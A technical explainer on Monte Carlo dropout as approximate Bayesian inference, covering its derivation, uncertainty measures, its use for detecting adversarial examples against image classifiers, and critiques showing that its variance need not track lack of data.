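# Monte Carlo dropout: where its uncertainty estimates fail, and what that means for defending against adversarial examples

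## Dropout, model uncertainty and adversarial examples

Monte Carlo dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network is about a prediction. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units each time the network processes an example. Practitioners normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on. The network processes the same input many times, with a different random selection of units switched off each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate.

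Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, presented Monte Carlo dropout as a form of Bayesian inference, which expresses uncertainty as probabilities, that takes little computation. By 2017 other researchers were using the spread of its predictions to look for adversarial examples, inputs that someone has slightly altered to make a network give a wrong answer.

People use Monte Carlo dropout for different purposes, and evidence that it works for one does not carry over to the others. An engineer may read a large spread in the outputs as a warning that an ordinary prediction is unreliable. A security team may reject every input whose spread exceeds some threshold as a probable attack. A defender may also ignore the spread and leave dropout on because random outputs make it harder for an attacker to work out which change to the input will cause a wrong prediction.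 The spread could track errors on ordinary inputs well and still be useless against an attacker who chooses inputs that keep it small.

The method is ten years old and still common. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, applied it to a network that predicts how a steel bumper beam deforms in a crash, using dropout layers already built into PhysicsNeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for physics models. Chavare trained the network on 85 simulated crashes and ran 50 passes for each of five others. The simulated displacement stayed within two standard deviations of the average prediction at every time step. However, the five test crashes varied the same two steel thicknesses as the training crashes, so they are weak evidence about unfamiliar designs. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call Monte Carlo dropout widely used and list applications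 in brain-tumour imaging, skin-lesion diagnosis and soil analysis. Their own tests on small pictures of clothing gave mixed results, with one of two network designs remaining markedly overconfident.

### Ordinary dropout

Large networks tend to overfit: they fit chance patterns in the training examples that do not recur in new data. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, traced part of the problem to units that learn to compensate for one another's errors in ways that work only on the training set. Dropout prevents this by randomly removing units during training, so that no unit can rely on another being present.

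For each training example, dropout randomly and independently keeps or drops each unit. The chance of keeping a unit is the keep probability, and one minus this is the dropout rate. Papers use the letter p for either. Srivastava and colleagues use it for the keep probability, while Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019) use it for the dropout rate in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Common keep probabilities are 0.5 for units inside the network and 0.8 for its inputs.

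Each round of draws produces a dropout mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per unit. The network multiplies each unit's output by its entry, so a zero removes the unit from the computation, and that training step adjusts only the remaining part of the network. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, so training with dropout amounts to training a collection of 2ⁿ thinned networks that share one set of weights, though most of them are never sampled.

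After training, every unit is active, so each layer would receive more input on average than it did during training unless the weights were rescaled. Suppose a unit outputs 2 and has a keep probability of 0.5. During training it passes on 2 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 1. At prediction, Srivastava and colleagues multiply its outgoing weights by 0.5, so that it again contributes 1. An equivalent method divides the unit's output by the keep probability during training, so that it passes on 4 or 0, and needs no rescaling at prediction.

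The rescaled network only approximates the average of all the thinned ones, because a network is not linear and averaging its inputs is not the same as averaging its outputs, but the approximation works well. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, against sampling masks and averaging the predictions. Sampling needed about 50 passes to match the error rate of the single rescaled pass, and hardly improved on it after that. Practitioners therefore have a good reason to turn dropout off at prediction, because they get the same accuracy with about a fiftieth of the computation, and the same input always gives the same answer. However, the single pass discards the disagreement among the thinned networks, which Monte Carlo dropout recovers.

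### Bayesian neural networks and two kinds of uncertainty

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, but many other settings would fit the training data about as well and give different answers elsewhere. The trained weights contain no record of these alternatives, and a classifier's output probabilities don't supply that missing information. They come from a softmax, a final step that converts the network's raw scores (its logits) into positive numbers that add up to one. Gal and Ghahramani point out that a softmax can assign a class a probability near one for an input far from anything in the training data.

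A Bayesian neural network keeps all the settings and counts each according to its plausibility. The modeller begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that reflects no data. The training data D turn the prior into a posterior, written p(ω | D), which gives more probability to weights ω that account for the data better. The prediction for an input x is an average over the posterior:

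p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

Here p(y | x, ω) is the probability that a network with weights ω gives to the label y for input x. The formula averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighting each network by its probability given the data.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of useful size. By Bayes's rule, the posterior is the prior times the probability of the training labels given the weights, divided by the overall probability of those labels. The divisor is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and Kendall and Gal (2017) note in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that it has no analytic solution. Computing it by brute force is also infeasible. One of the digit classifiers that Srivastava and colleagues trained has more than 65 million parameters, and the integral would have a dimension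 for each. Methods that sample from the posterior exist, but they scale poorly to large datasets. Researchers therefore usually replace the true posterior with a simpler, approximate distribution. Gal and Ghahramani's central claim is that dropout training already fits such a distribution, and that each random mask draws a sample from it.

The uncertainty in a Bayesian prediction has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a hurried pen stroke that could be a 1 or a 7. Such a stroke stays ambiguous however many digits the network has trained on, and an even split between the two labels may be the best available prediction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If a network trained only on digits receives a photograph of a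 shoe, its training data doesn't determine how its weights should respond, and training on labelled shoes would remove the uncertainty.

Every plausible network in the averaging formula is undecided in the same way about the ambiguous digit, whereas for the shoe, each network may be quite sure of its answer while the answers conflict. The shoe is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. Kendall and Gal stress that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify such inputs, so detecting them requires epistemic uncertainty.

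### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that imperceptible changes to an image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. The same altered images often fooled other networks, including ones with different architectures or training data, a property now known as transferability. Research on adversarial examples continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the standard example of a panda image that a classifier labels correctly at first but mislabels after an imperceptible change.

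Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with distances such as L∞, L2 and L0. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and the L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen distance. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. Researchers use these distances because they are easy to compute and compare, although none closely matches human perception.

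The quickest attack is the fast gradient method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is for the correct label y, with respect to each pixel. Every pixel then moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

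Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such a crude step is powerful because many small changes add up. If a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m, and every input changes by ε in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the sum shifts by almost 8, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also found that ordinary dropout, used only during training, gives no significant protection.

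Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats this step many times with a smaller step size α. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region around the original image, the attack moves the image back to the nearest permitted point, an operation written Π:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture concerns networks whose gradient the attacker can compute reliably, which random masks make harder. Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence by training networks on adversarial examples generated against them as they learned, a method called adversarial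 training. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, still classified 46% of images correctly under a strong PGD attack.

Fast gradient and PGD attacks fix the budget and do as much harm as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead search for the smallest change δ that makes the network output a chosen wrong label t. In its L2 form their attack uses gradient descent to

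minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f compares the logit of the best-scoring other class with the logit of t. The term f falls as t pulls ahead and stops falling once the lead reaches a margin κ, and a search over values of c balances a small change against a successful one. With κ at zero the network only just prefers the wrong label. A larger κ produces images that it misclassifies with high confidence.

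### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on every image. A defence's score therefore means little unless we know the attacker's goal and what information the attacker had.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, set out three levels of knowledge for an attacker who faces a detector, a component that rejects suspicious inputs:

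- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the detector exists. This attacker may have the classifier's weights and mount a strong attack on it, but makes no attempt to avoid detection.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows which kind of defence is in place and how its owner trained it, but lacks its parameters and the exact training data. The natural course is to train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and rely on transferability.
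- A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters, and can write a loss function that rewards fooling the classifier and the detector together.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its weights. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. An attack can be both, but an attacker who has all the weights may still ignore the detector. Carlini and Wagner treat the zero-knowledge test as a minimum that any detector should pass easily, and the adaptive white-box attack as the most powerful threat.

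With Monte Carlo dropout, the defender draws new masks for every prediction, so even a fully informed attacker cannot know which masks will be used. But the attacker does know the keep probability and can sample as many masks as the computing budget allows.

### Why uncertainty looked like a defence

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural images occupy a very small part of the space of all images. Researchers often picture that part as a thin surface, called the data manifold. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) argued in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that an adversarial change must push an image off this surface, into a region where the network had no training data. They reasoned that moving along the surface can turn an image of one thing into an image of another, whereas an adversarial change leaves the image's meaning as it was.

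If that is right, a detector needs some way to measure distance from the data. Smith and Gal explain that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two images look alike, and that models of how probable an image is are hard to scale to so many dimensions. Epistemic uncertainty could be used instead because, in theory, it rises away from the training data, and Monte Carlo dropout could estimate it from networks that people had already trained.

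Feinman and colleagues state the off-the-surface claim as an assumption, and there were other explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues' additive explanation, for example, does not depend on the altered image being far from the data. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, offered early support for the claim. They found that uncertainty rose on adversarial digits and took this as a sign that the digits lay outside the training distribution. That inference holds only if the uncertainty estimate responds to distance from the data, which is the same property a detector would need.

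Even if adversarial examples do lie off the surface, the defence also needs the dropout approximation to be uncertain wherever the true posterior would be, and attackers to be unable to find the places where it is not. Li and Gal warn in the same paper that standard dropout inference can severely underestimate a model's uncertainty.

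## How Monte Carlo dropout approximates Bayesian inference

Gal and Ghahramani left dropout training unchanged. They started from variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior, and made a series of choices that led to the loss people already minimise when they train a network with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights).

### Turning inference into optimisation

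Variational inference takes a family of distributions q(ω) that are easy to sample from and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(ω) log [ q(ω) / p(ω) ] dω

This is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the divergence from q to the posterior directly, because the formula contains the posterior itself. Bayes's rule supplies a way round. With X for the training inputs and Y for their labels,

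log p(Y | X) = ELBO(q) + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω | X, Y))

ELBO(q) = ∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω − KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The log evidence, on the left-hand side of the first equation, does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, which is why its full name is the evidence lower bound.

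The modeller has everything needed to estimate the ELBO. Its integral, the data term, is large when weights drawn from q give the training labels high probability. Its KL term measures how much q differs from the prior, and subtracting this term makes q less likely to concentrate on weights that merely fit the training set.

This step assumes that the chosen family contains something close to the posterior. If it doesn't, the result depends on how the KL divergence treats different kinds of mismatch. Li and Gal explain that it penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has none, but not for leaving out places where the posterior has plenty. Suppose the posterior has two equally likely, well-separated peaks. A q that matches one peak perfectly and ignores the other has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, whereas a q that puts any probability where the posterior has none has an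 infinite divergence. Variational methods therefore tend to produce distributions that are too narrow. When Gal and Ghahramani used dropout to fill gaps in a record of solar irradiance, the model was overconfident, which they attributed to variational inference in general.

### Random masks as random weights

Dropout switches off units, whereas q is a distribution over weights. Translating one into the other is simple, because switching off a unit has the same effect on the next layer as setting every weight that leaves the unit to zero. For layer i, Gal and Ghahramani define the random weight matrix as

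Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ)

Mᵢ is a matrix of fixed numbers. The vector zᵢ is the dropout mask for the units feeding into the layer, and diag(zᵢ) is a matrix with the mask along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of the mask is a Bernoulli variable, equal to 1 with the keep probability pᵢ and to 0 otherwise. If M has the rows (2, −1) and (0.5, 3) and the mask z is (1, 0), then W = M diag(z) has the rows (2, 0) and (0.5, 0). The mask sets the second column, which holds the weights leaving the second unit, to zero.

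Training adjusts only the matrices Mᵢ. The modeller sets the keep probabilities by hand, although later researchers found ways to learn them. The method was attractive because it adds no parameters, whereas earlier variational methods typically doubled the number by giving every weight its own mean and variance.

The approximating distribution q belongs to a very restricted family. A weight with the fitted value 2 can be 2 or 0 under q, but never 1.9. Dropout sets all the weights leaving a unit to zero together, and it drops different units independently. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, write q as a finite set of points, each with a fixed probability, and note that a single fitted set of weights determines where all the points lie. Critics of the derivation mainly question whether such a distribution can stand in for a real posterior.

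The theory also requires dropout before every layer of weights, but most people apply it to fewer layers. In image classifiers they usually apply it only near the output, as Gal and Ghahramani did in their experiment on handwritten digits. Their appendix describes such a network as a mixture of Bayesian layers and layers with a single best estimate of their weights. The network's outputs can differ between passes only because of uncertainty about the weights that dropout is applied to.

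### One mask for each training example

The data term still contains an integral over q, which here is an average over every possible mask. Assuming the labels are independent given the weights, their joint log-probability is a sum over the N training examples, so the integral splits into N integrals, one per example. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each integral with one random draw. They sample a mask, run the example through the masked network and take the log-probability of its label.

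A single draw gives a noisy estimate that is correct on average. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, takes many small steps along noisy gradient estimates, so the noise averages out. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, it therefore converges to the same limit as it would with the exact integral. Training on small random batches works for the same reason, provided the data term for the batch is scaled up to the size of the full dataset.

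This procedure is ordinary dropout training, which draws a fresh mask for each example and uses the same mask to compute that example's gradient. It adds noise to the optimisation but does not approximate the target any further.

### How the KL term becomes weight decay

The KL term compares q with the prior. Gal and Ghahramani use a Gaussian prior in which every weight has mean zero and variance 1/l², where l is the prior length-scale. A small l allows large weights, which let the network's output change rapidly with its input.

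The Bernoulli q causes a difficulty here. All its probability sits on a finite set of points, and a Gaussian gives any finite set of points a probability of zero, so the ratio inside the KL formula is undefined. Gal and Ghahramani therefore blur q slightly. For a column of weights w with fitted values m, they use a mixture of two narrow Gaussians with standard deviation s:

q(w) = p · N(m, s²I) + (1 − p) · N(0, s²I)

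The column lies very close to m with probability p, and very close to zero otherwise.

The divergence from the prior now has two parts. One is the average of minus the log of the prior, which can be worked out exactly. For a Gaussian prior it grows with the squared size of the weights, and since the column is near m a fraction p of the time, it contributes (p l²/2)‖m‖². The other part is minus the entropy of q, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and this has no exact formula for a mixture. Gal and Ghahramani assume that each column is long (the layer has many units), that its fitted values are scattered like draws from a normal distribution, and that s is small. The two Gaussians then hardly overlap, and the entropy of the mixture is almost the same wherever m lies. It becomes a constant with no influence on training, which leaves

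KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω)) ≈ Σᵢ (pᵢ l² / 2) ‖Mᵢ‖² + constant

where ‖Mᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Mᵢ. This is weight decay.

The constant is a problem because it grows without limit as s approaches zero, and only s = 0 gives dropout exactly. Gal and Ghahramani set s to the rounding precision of a computer, about 10⁻³³ in quadruple-precision arithmetic. The logarithm of s is then about −76, so the constant is large but finite, and the added noise is so small that the machine in effect stores it as zero. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, do not accept that this fixes the KL divergence, and show that this approach is a special case of a different objective, which they call the quasi-KL divergence.

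### The dropout loss and the prior it implies

Changing the sign of the ELBO turns it into a loss to minimise. Dividing by N and by a further constant τ gives

loss = (1/N) Σₙ [ −log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω̂ₙ) / τ ] + Σᵢ (pᵢ l² / 2Nτ) ‖Mᵢ‖²

Here ω̂ₙ is the set of weights left after applying the nth example's random mask. The biases, constants that the network adds to each unit's input, receive a similar penalty without the factor pᵢ.

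For regression, where the network predicts a number, Gal and Ghahramani assume that the observed answer equals the output plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/τ. They call τ the model precision. Apart from a constant, the term in square brackets is then half the squared error. For classification they set τ to 1, and the bracket is the usual softmax loss. In both cases the result is the ordinary dropout loss with a weight-decay coefficient of

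λ = p l² / (2Nτ)

An engineer can also use this equation to work out which prior an existing network implies. Take a classifier trained on 60,000 examples with a keep probability of 0.5 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Solving for l² gives 120, so the implied prior on the weights has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The engineer probably chose the weight decay for its accuracy on held-out data, without considering whether weights of that size were plausible before seeing the data. With no weight decay, l is zero and the prior is infinitely wide, so it isn't a proper probability distribution. If layers have different keep probabilities but share one weight-decay coefficient, the implied length-scale differs between them.

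*BayesDLL* (Kim and Hospedales, 2023), a later library of approximate Bayesian methods for large networks, uses the same loss with some changes. It writes the penalty in terms of the prior variance and the dropout rate, which matches the penalty above when the prior is centred on zero. It drops individual weights, so users don't have to insert dropout layers into their code. It also allows the prior to be centred on the weights of an already trained network, in which case a dropped weight returns to its earlier value instead of to zero. At prediction, however, it often skips the random draws and uses the fitted weights alone, which gives one fixed answer per input and no spread from which to estimate uncertainty.

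### The link to Gaussian processes

Gal and Ghahramani describe Monte Carlo dropout as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its covariance function K(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Gaussian processes give good uncertainty estimates on small problems, but exact computation requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of examples.

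The connection with networks comes from a particular covariance function:

K(x, x′) = ∫ p(w) p(b) g(wᵀx + b) g(wᵀx′ + b) dw db

The function g is the non-linearity that each unit applies to its input, so the integral averages over all possible hidden units, with weights w and bias b drawn from their priors. Gal and Ghahramani replace it with an average over a finite number of randomly drawn units. A Gaussian process with this approximate covariance is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer of those units and Gaussian priors on its weights. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one process into the next, and applying a similar construction at each stage gives a deep network. For the later stages, they approximate the integral with a single term.

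Two approximations separate dropout from the deep Gaussian process. A finite network approximates the process, and q approximates the posterior over that network's weights. The Gaussian process isn't essential to the argument, since Li and Gal reach the same use of dropout by starting with a network that has Gaussian priors on its weights.

The Gaussian process helps explain why the choice of activation function g affects the uncertainty. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output can grow indefinitely, whereas a tanh unit levels off at 1 and −1. Gal and Ghahramani trained both kinds of network on atmospheric carbon dioxide records and extended the predictions beyond the data. Uncertainty kept growing for the ReLU network but stayed bounded for the tanh network. The two networks correspond to different covariance functions,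 and therefore to different prior assumptions about the curve. An engineer who picks tanh because it trains well also unintentionally makes an assumption about how uncertain the model should be on unfamiliar inputs.

### Predictions from repeated passes

Suppose the user makes T passes on an input x, drawing new masks each time, and pass t returns the output ŷₜ. In a regression problem, the prediction and its variance are

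mean = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − mean²

The last two terms of the variance are the spread of the passes, which stands for epistemic uncertainty. The added 1/τ is the noise that the model assumes in the observations themselves, and it comes from rearranging the weight-decay equation:

τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

Suppose a network has a keep probability of 0.9, a prior length-scale of 1, a weight decay of 0.00001 and 1,000 training examples. Then τ is 45 and the noise variance is about 0.022. If four passes return 1.8, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.2, their mean is 2.0 and their variance is 0.02. Adding the noise variance gives a total of about 0.042, or a standard deviation of about 0.21. If all four passes returned 2.0, the standard deviation would still be about 0.15. This minimum is the same for every input, so it cannot represent noise that varies between inputs.

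The formula is easy to misuse. Its p is the keep probability, but many software packages take the dropout rate, and entering 0.1 where the formula needs 0.9 makes the noise variance nine times too large. The factor of 2 belongs in the formula only if the loss uses half the squared error rather than the full squared error.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots, but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean. The passes are independent, so with enough hardware they can run in parallel and take no longer than a single pass.

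To test the estimates, Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets of between 308 and 515,345 examples. They measured each method's prediction error and the log-probability it gave to the true answers, which is lower when a method is too confident or not confident enough. Dropout matched or beat both methods on every dataset, except that one of them had a lower prediction error on a small set of yacht designs. The masks helped, since setting the dropout rate to zero on Boston house prices lowered the average log-probability from −2.46 to −2.59. This is good evidence that the method works on familiar data, but the test examples were always a random portion of the same dataset, so the scores don't show how it behaves on new kinds of input.

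The derivation also does not guarantee that the variance has a meaningful scale. Gal and Ghahramani note in their appendix that dropout uncertainty is not calibrated, meaning that its size need not match how often or how badly the model is wrong. A standard deviation of 5 is high if most inputs have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have standard deviations between 10 and 15. Gal and Ghahramani suggest ranking each new value against those from the training set. A user who wants to reject uncertain inputs therefore has to choose a separate threshold for each model.

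### Measuring disagreement between class predictions

A classifier returns a list of class probabilities on each pass. Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of a 1 in steps and made 100 passes for each of the twelve resulting images. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images it classified as 5, the probability of that class varied widely from pass to pass, which a single pass would not have shown. To summarise this variation, the lists from T passes can be reduced to one number in several ways.

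Let pₜ(c) be the probability of class c on pass t, and let p̄(c) be its average over all T passes. Smith and Gal compare three main measures. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) log p̄(c)

It is zero when the average gives one class a probability of 1, and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when all classes are equally likely. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the single passes:

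I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Softmax variance is the variance of each class's probability across the passes, averaged over the C classes:

V = (1/C) Σ_c (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ(c) − p̄(c))²

A two-class example, in natural logarithms, shows how they differ.

| What the passes return | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of single passes | Mutual information | Softmax variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
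| Half (0.99, 0.01), half (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 |
| All (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both of the first two rows, so their predictive entropy is the same. But the first row is the pattern expected for the ambiguous pen stroke, and the second is the one expected for the photograph of a shoe. The two cases can be distinguished by their mutual information, which is zero in the first row and high in the second.

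In information theory, mutual information is the amount that someone would expect to learn about the weights by being told the true label of x. If every plausible setting of the weights makes the same prediction, the label cannot favour one setting over another, so the mutual information is zero. The quantity is symmetric, so it also equals the amount that someone would expect to learn about the label by being told the weights. The formula above uses this second form because the entropy of a short list of class probabilities is much easier to compute than the entropy of a distribution over millions of weights.

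Researchers first used the measure to choose which examples to have labeled. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposed picking the input on which the plausible parameters disagree most, a method it called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. The same quantity is also known as expected information gain and, as *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) explains, as query by committee, which averages the KL divergence between each member's prediction and the committee's. BALD is still popular, and *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) starts from it to choose many examples at once. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) cautions that people often apply BALD to Monte Carlo dropout even though the updating there is not Bayesian. Under dropout the weights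 vary only through the mask, so the score strictly measures how much the label would reveal about which mask was drawn.

Softmax variance has no such interpretation, and people adopted it mainly because it was simple and worked fairly well. Smith and Gal offer an explanation for its success. Written out in full, mutual information is

I = Σ_c [ (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(c) log pₜ(c) − p̄(c) log p̄(c) ]

Near p = 1, log p is approximately p − 1, the first term of its Taylor series. Substituting this for both logarithms gives

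I ≈ Σ_c [ (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(c)² − p̄(c)² ] − Σ_c [ (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(c) − p̄(c) ]

The second sum is zero because p̄(c) is defined as the average of the pₜ(c). The first is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities, which equals C times V. Softmax variance is therefore the leading term of mutual information, up to a constant factor.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the probabilities involved. If half the passes return (0.6, 0.4) and half return (0.4, 0.6), mutual information is 0.0201 and C times V is 0.0200. For the contradictory passes in the table, they are 0.637 and 0.480. The relative gap is much larger when all the passes favor the same class but give the other class very different small probabilities. If half of them give the unlikely class a probability of 0.001 and half give it 0.05, mutual information is 0.0155 and C times V is 0.0012, about thirteen times smaller. The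 two measures can therefore rank the same inputs differently, especially when the network is confident.

Both measures are too low on average when computed from only a few passes. With one pass, both are exactly zero because there is no second prediction to compare with the first.

Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, because it equals predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual passes, which cannot be negative. In the last row of the table, an averaged prediction of (0.99, 0.01) caps mutual information at 0.056, whatever the individual passes were. Smith and Gal point out that an adversarial attack that makes the averaged prediction confident in a wrong label therefore forces mutual information down too, even if the attacker does not target it.

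## Why disagreement between dropout passes need not measure ignorance

Mutual information and softmax variance both measure how much the passes of a dropout network disagree. A measure of ignorance should be large where the training data do not determine the answer, and it should shrink as more data do. Disagreement between dropout passes can lack both properties, which is easy to see in small models whose exact posterior is known. Defenders of the method reply that an engineer can adjust the keep probability, and that a badly scaled estimate may still rank inputs usefully.

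### More data need not reduce the spread

Take a network with a single weight w, which multiplies the input. The input is always 1 and the true weight is 2, so the labels average 2. With a keep probability of 0.8, a fifth of the passes return zero whatever the weight is. The others return w/0.8 after the usual rescaling. Apart from the noise in the labels, which training cannot change, the average squared error is

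(2 − w)² + 0.25w²

The first term is the squared error of the average prediction, and the second is the variance of the passes. Their sum is smallest at w = 1.6, where the surviving passes return exactly 2 and the rest return 0, so the variance is 0.64. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so the variance is the same after one example as after a million.

By contrast, if the noise and the prior both have variance 1, exact Bayesian inference gives the weight a posterior variance of 1/(N + 1) after N examples, which falls towards zero as N grows.

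The calculation above leaves out weight decay, which represents the prior. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, solves the dropout version of linear regression with the prior included. For the one-weight network, this solution gives a dropout variance of 0.64 · (N/(N + 1))².

| Training examples | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
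| 10 | 0.091 | 0.529 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.627 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.640 |

Including the prior makes the problem worse, because the dropout variance then rises as data arrive. With no data, the penalty keeps the weight at zero, so every pass gives the same output even though there is no evidence to support it.

Ian Osband raised this objection in a 2016 workshop paper. In 2018, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer stated it for any network and any loss in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Duplicating the whole training set leaves the distribution of dropout predictions unchanged, because training minimises an average over the examples and copying every example does not alter that average. They admit that the result is somewhat contrived. It also assumes that the weight penalty keeps its strength relative to the average loss, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's formula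 the penalty weakens as N grows. But the table already follows that formula, and the variance still does not fall.

Osband and colleagues study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and must identify those it has hardly tried. If it relies on dropout for this, it cannot distinguish an outcome observed once from one observed a thousand times. Dropout performed poorly in their tests on a grid where only one sequence of moves earned a reward.

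Without weight decay, the dropout variance of the one-weight network depends on neither the location nor the amount of the training data. At an input x it is 0.64x², which is 0.0064 at x = 0.1 and 5.76 at x = 3. The exact variance also grows with the square of the input, because an error in the slope matters more further from zero, but it equals x²/(1 + Σxₙ²), where the sum runs over the training inputs. A hundred training examples at x = 3 would therefore reduce the exact variance there to 0.01 and leave the dropout variance at 5.76.

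In a model with two weights, dropout can even assign more variance to a familiar input than to an unfamiliar one. Suppose every training input is (1, 0), so the data constrain only the first weight. After 100 examples, the exact variance is 0.01 for the input (1, 0) and 1 for the input (0, 1), which the model has never seen. Weight decay has pulled the second weight to zero, so every dropout pass returns 0 for (0, 1) and the dropout variance is zero, compared with 0.63 for (1, 0). Changing the keep probability doesn't correct this, because dropping a weight of zero has no effect on the output. A large network reuses its weights across many inputs, so it will seldom fail this completely, and only experiments can show how often it comes close.

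### How the network's design sets the spread

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's mathematics. They consider a linear network that adds up K weights, each with an input of 1 and its own entry in the dropout mask. Training without weight decay drives all the weights to the same value. If p is the keep probability and ȳ is the average label, the variance of the passes is then

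K p (1 − p) ȳ² / (Kp − p + 1)²

With K = 1, p = 0.8 and ȳ = 2, this gives a variance of 0.64, as in the one-weight network. For large K the variance is close to (1 − p)ȳ²/(pK), so doubling the number of units roughly halves it. The formula doesn't include the number of examples or the noise in the labels.

To check the formula, Verdoja and Kyrki trained networks of 500 weights on two sets of 3,200 random numbers. Both sets had a mean of 10, but their standard deviations were 1 and 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula predicts a variance of 0.050 between dropout passes, and they measured 0.058 on the cleaner set and 0.076 on the noisier one. At a rate of 0.5, it predicts 0.199, and they measured 0.214 and 0.249. Increasing the data's standard deviation tenfold raised the variance by less than a third, while raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled it.

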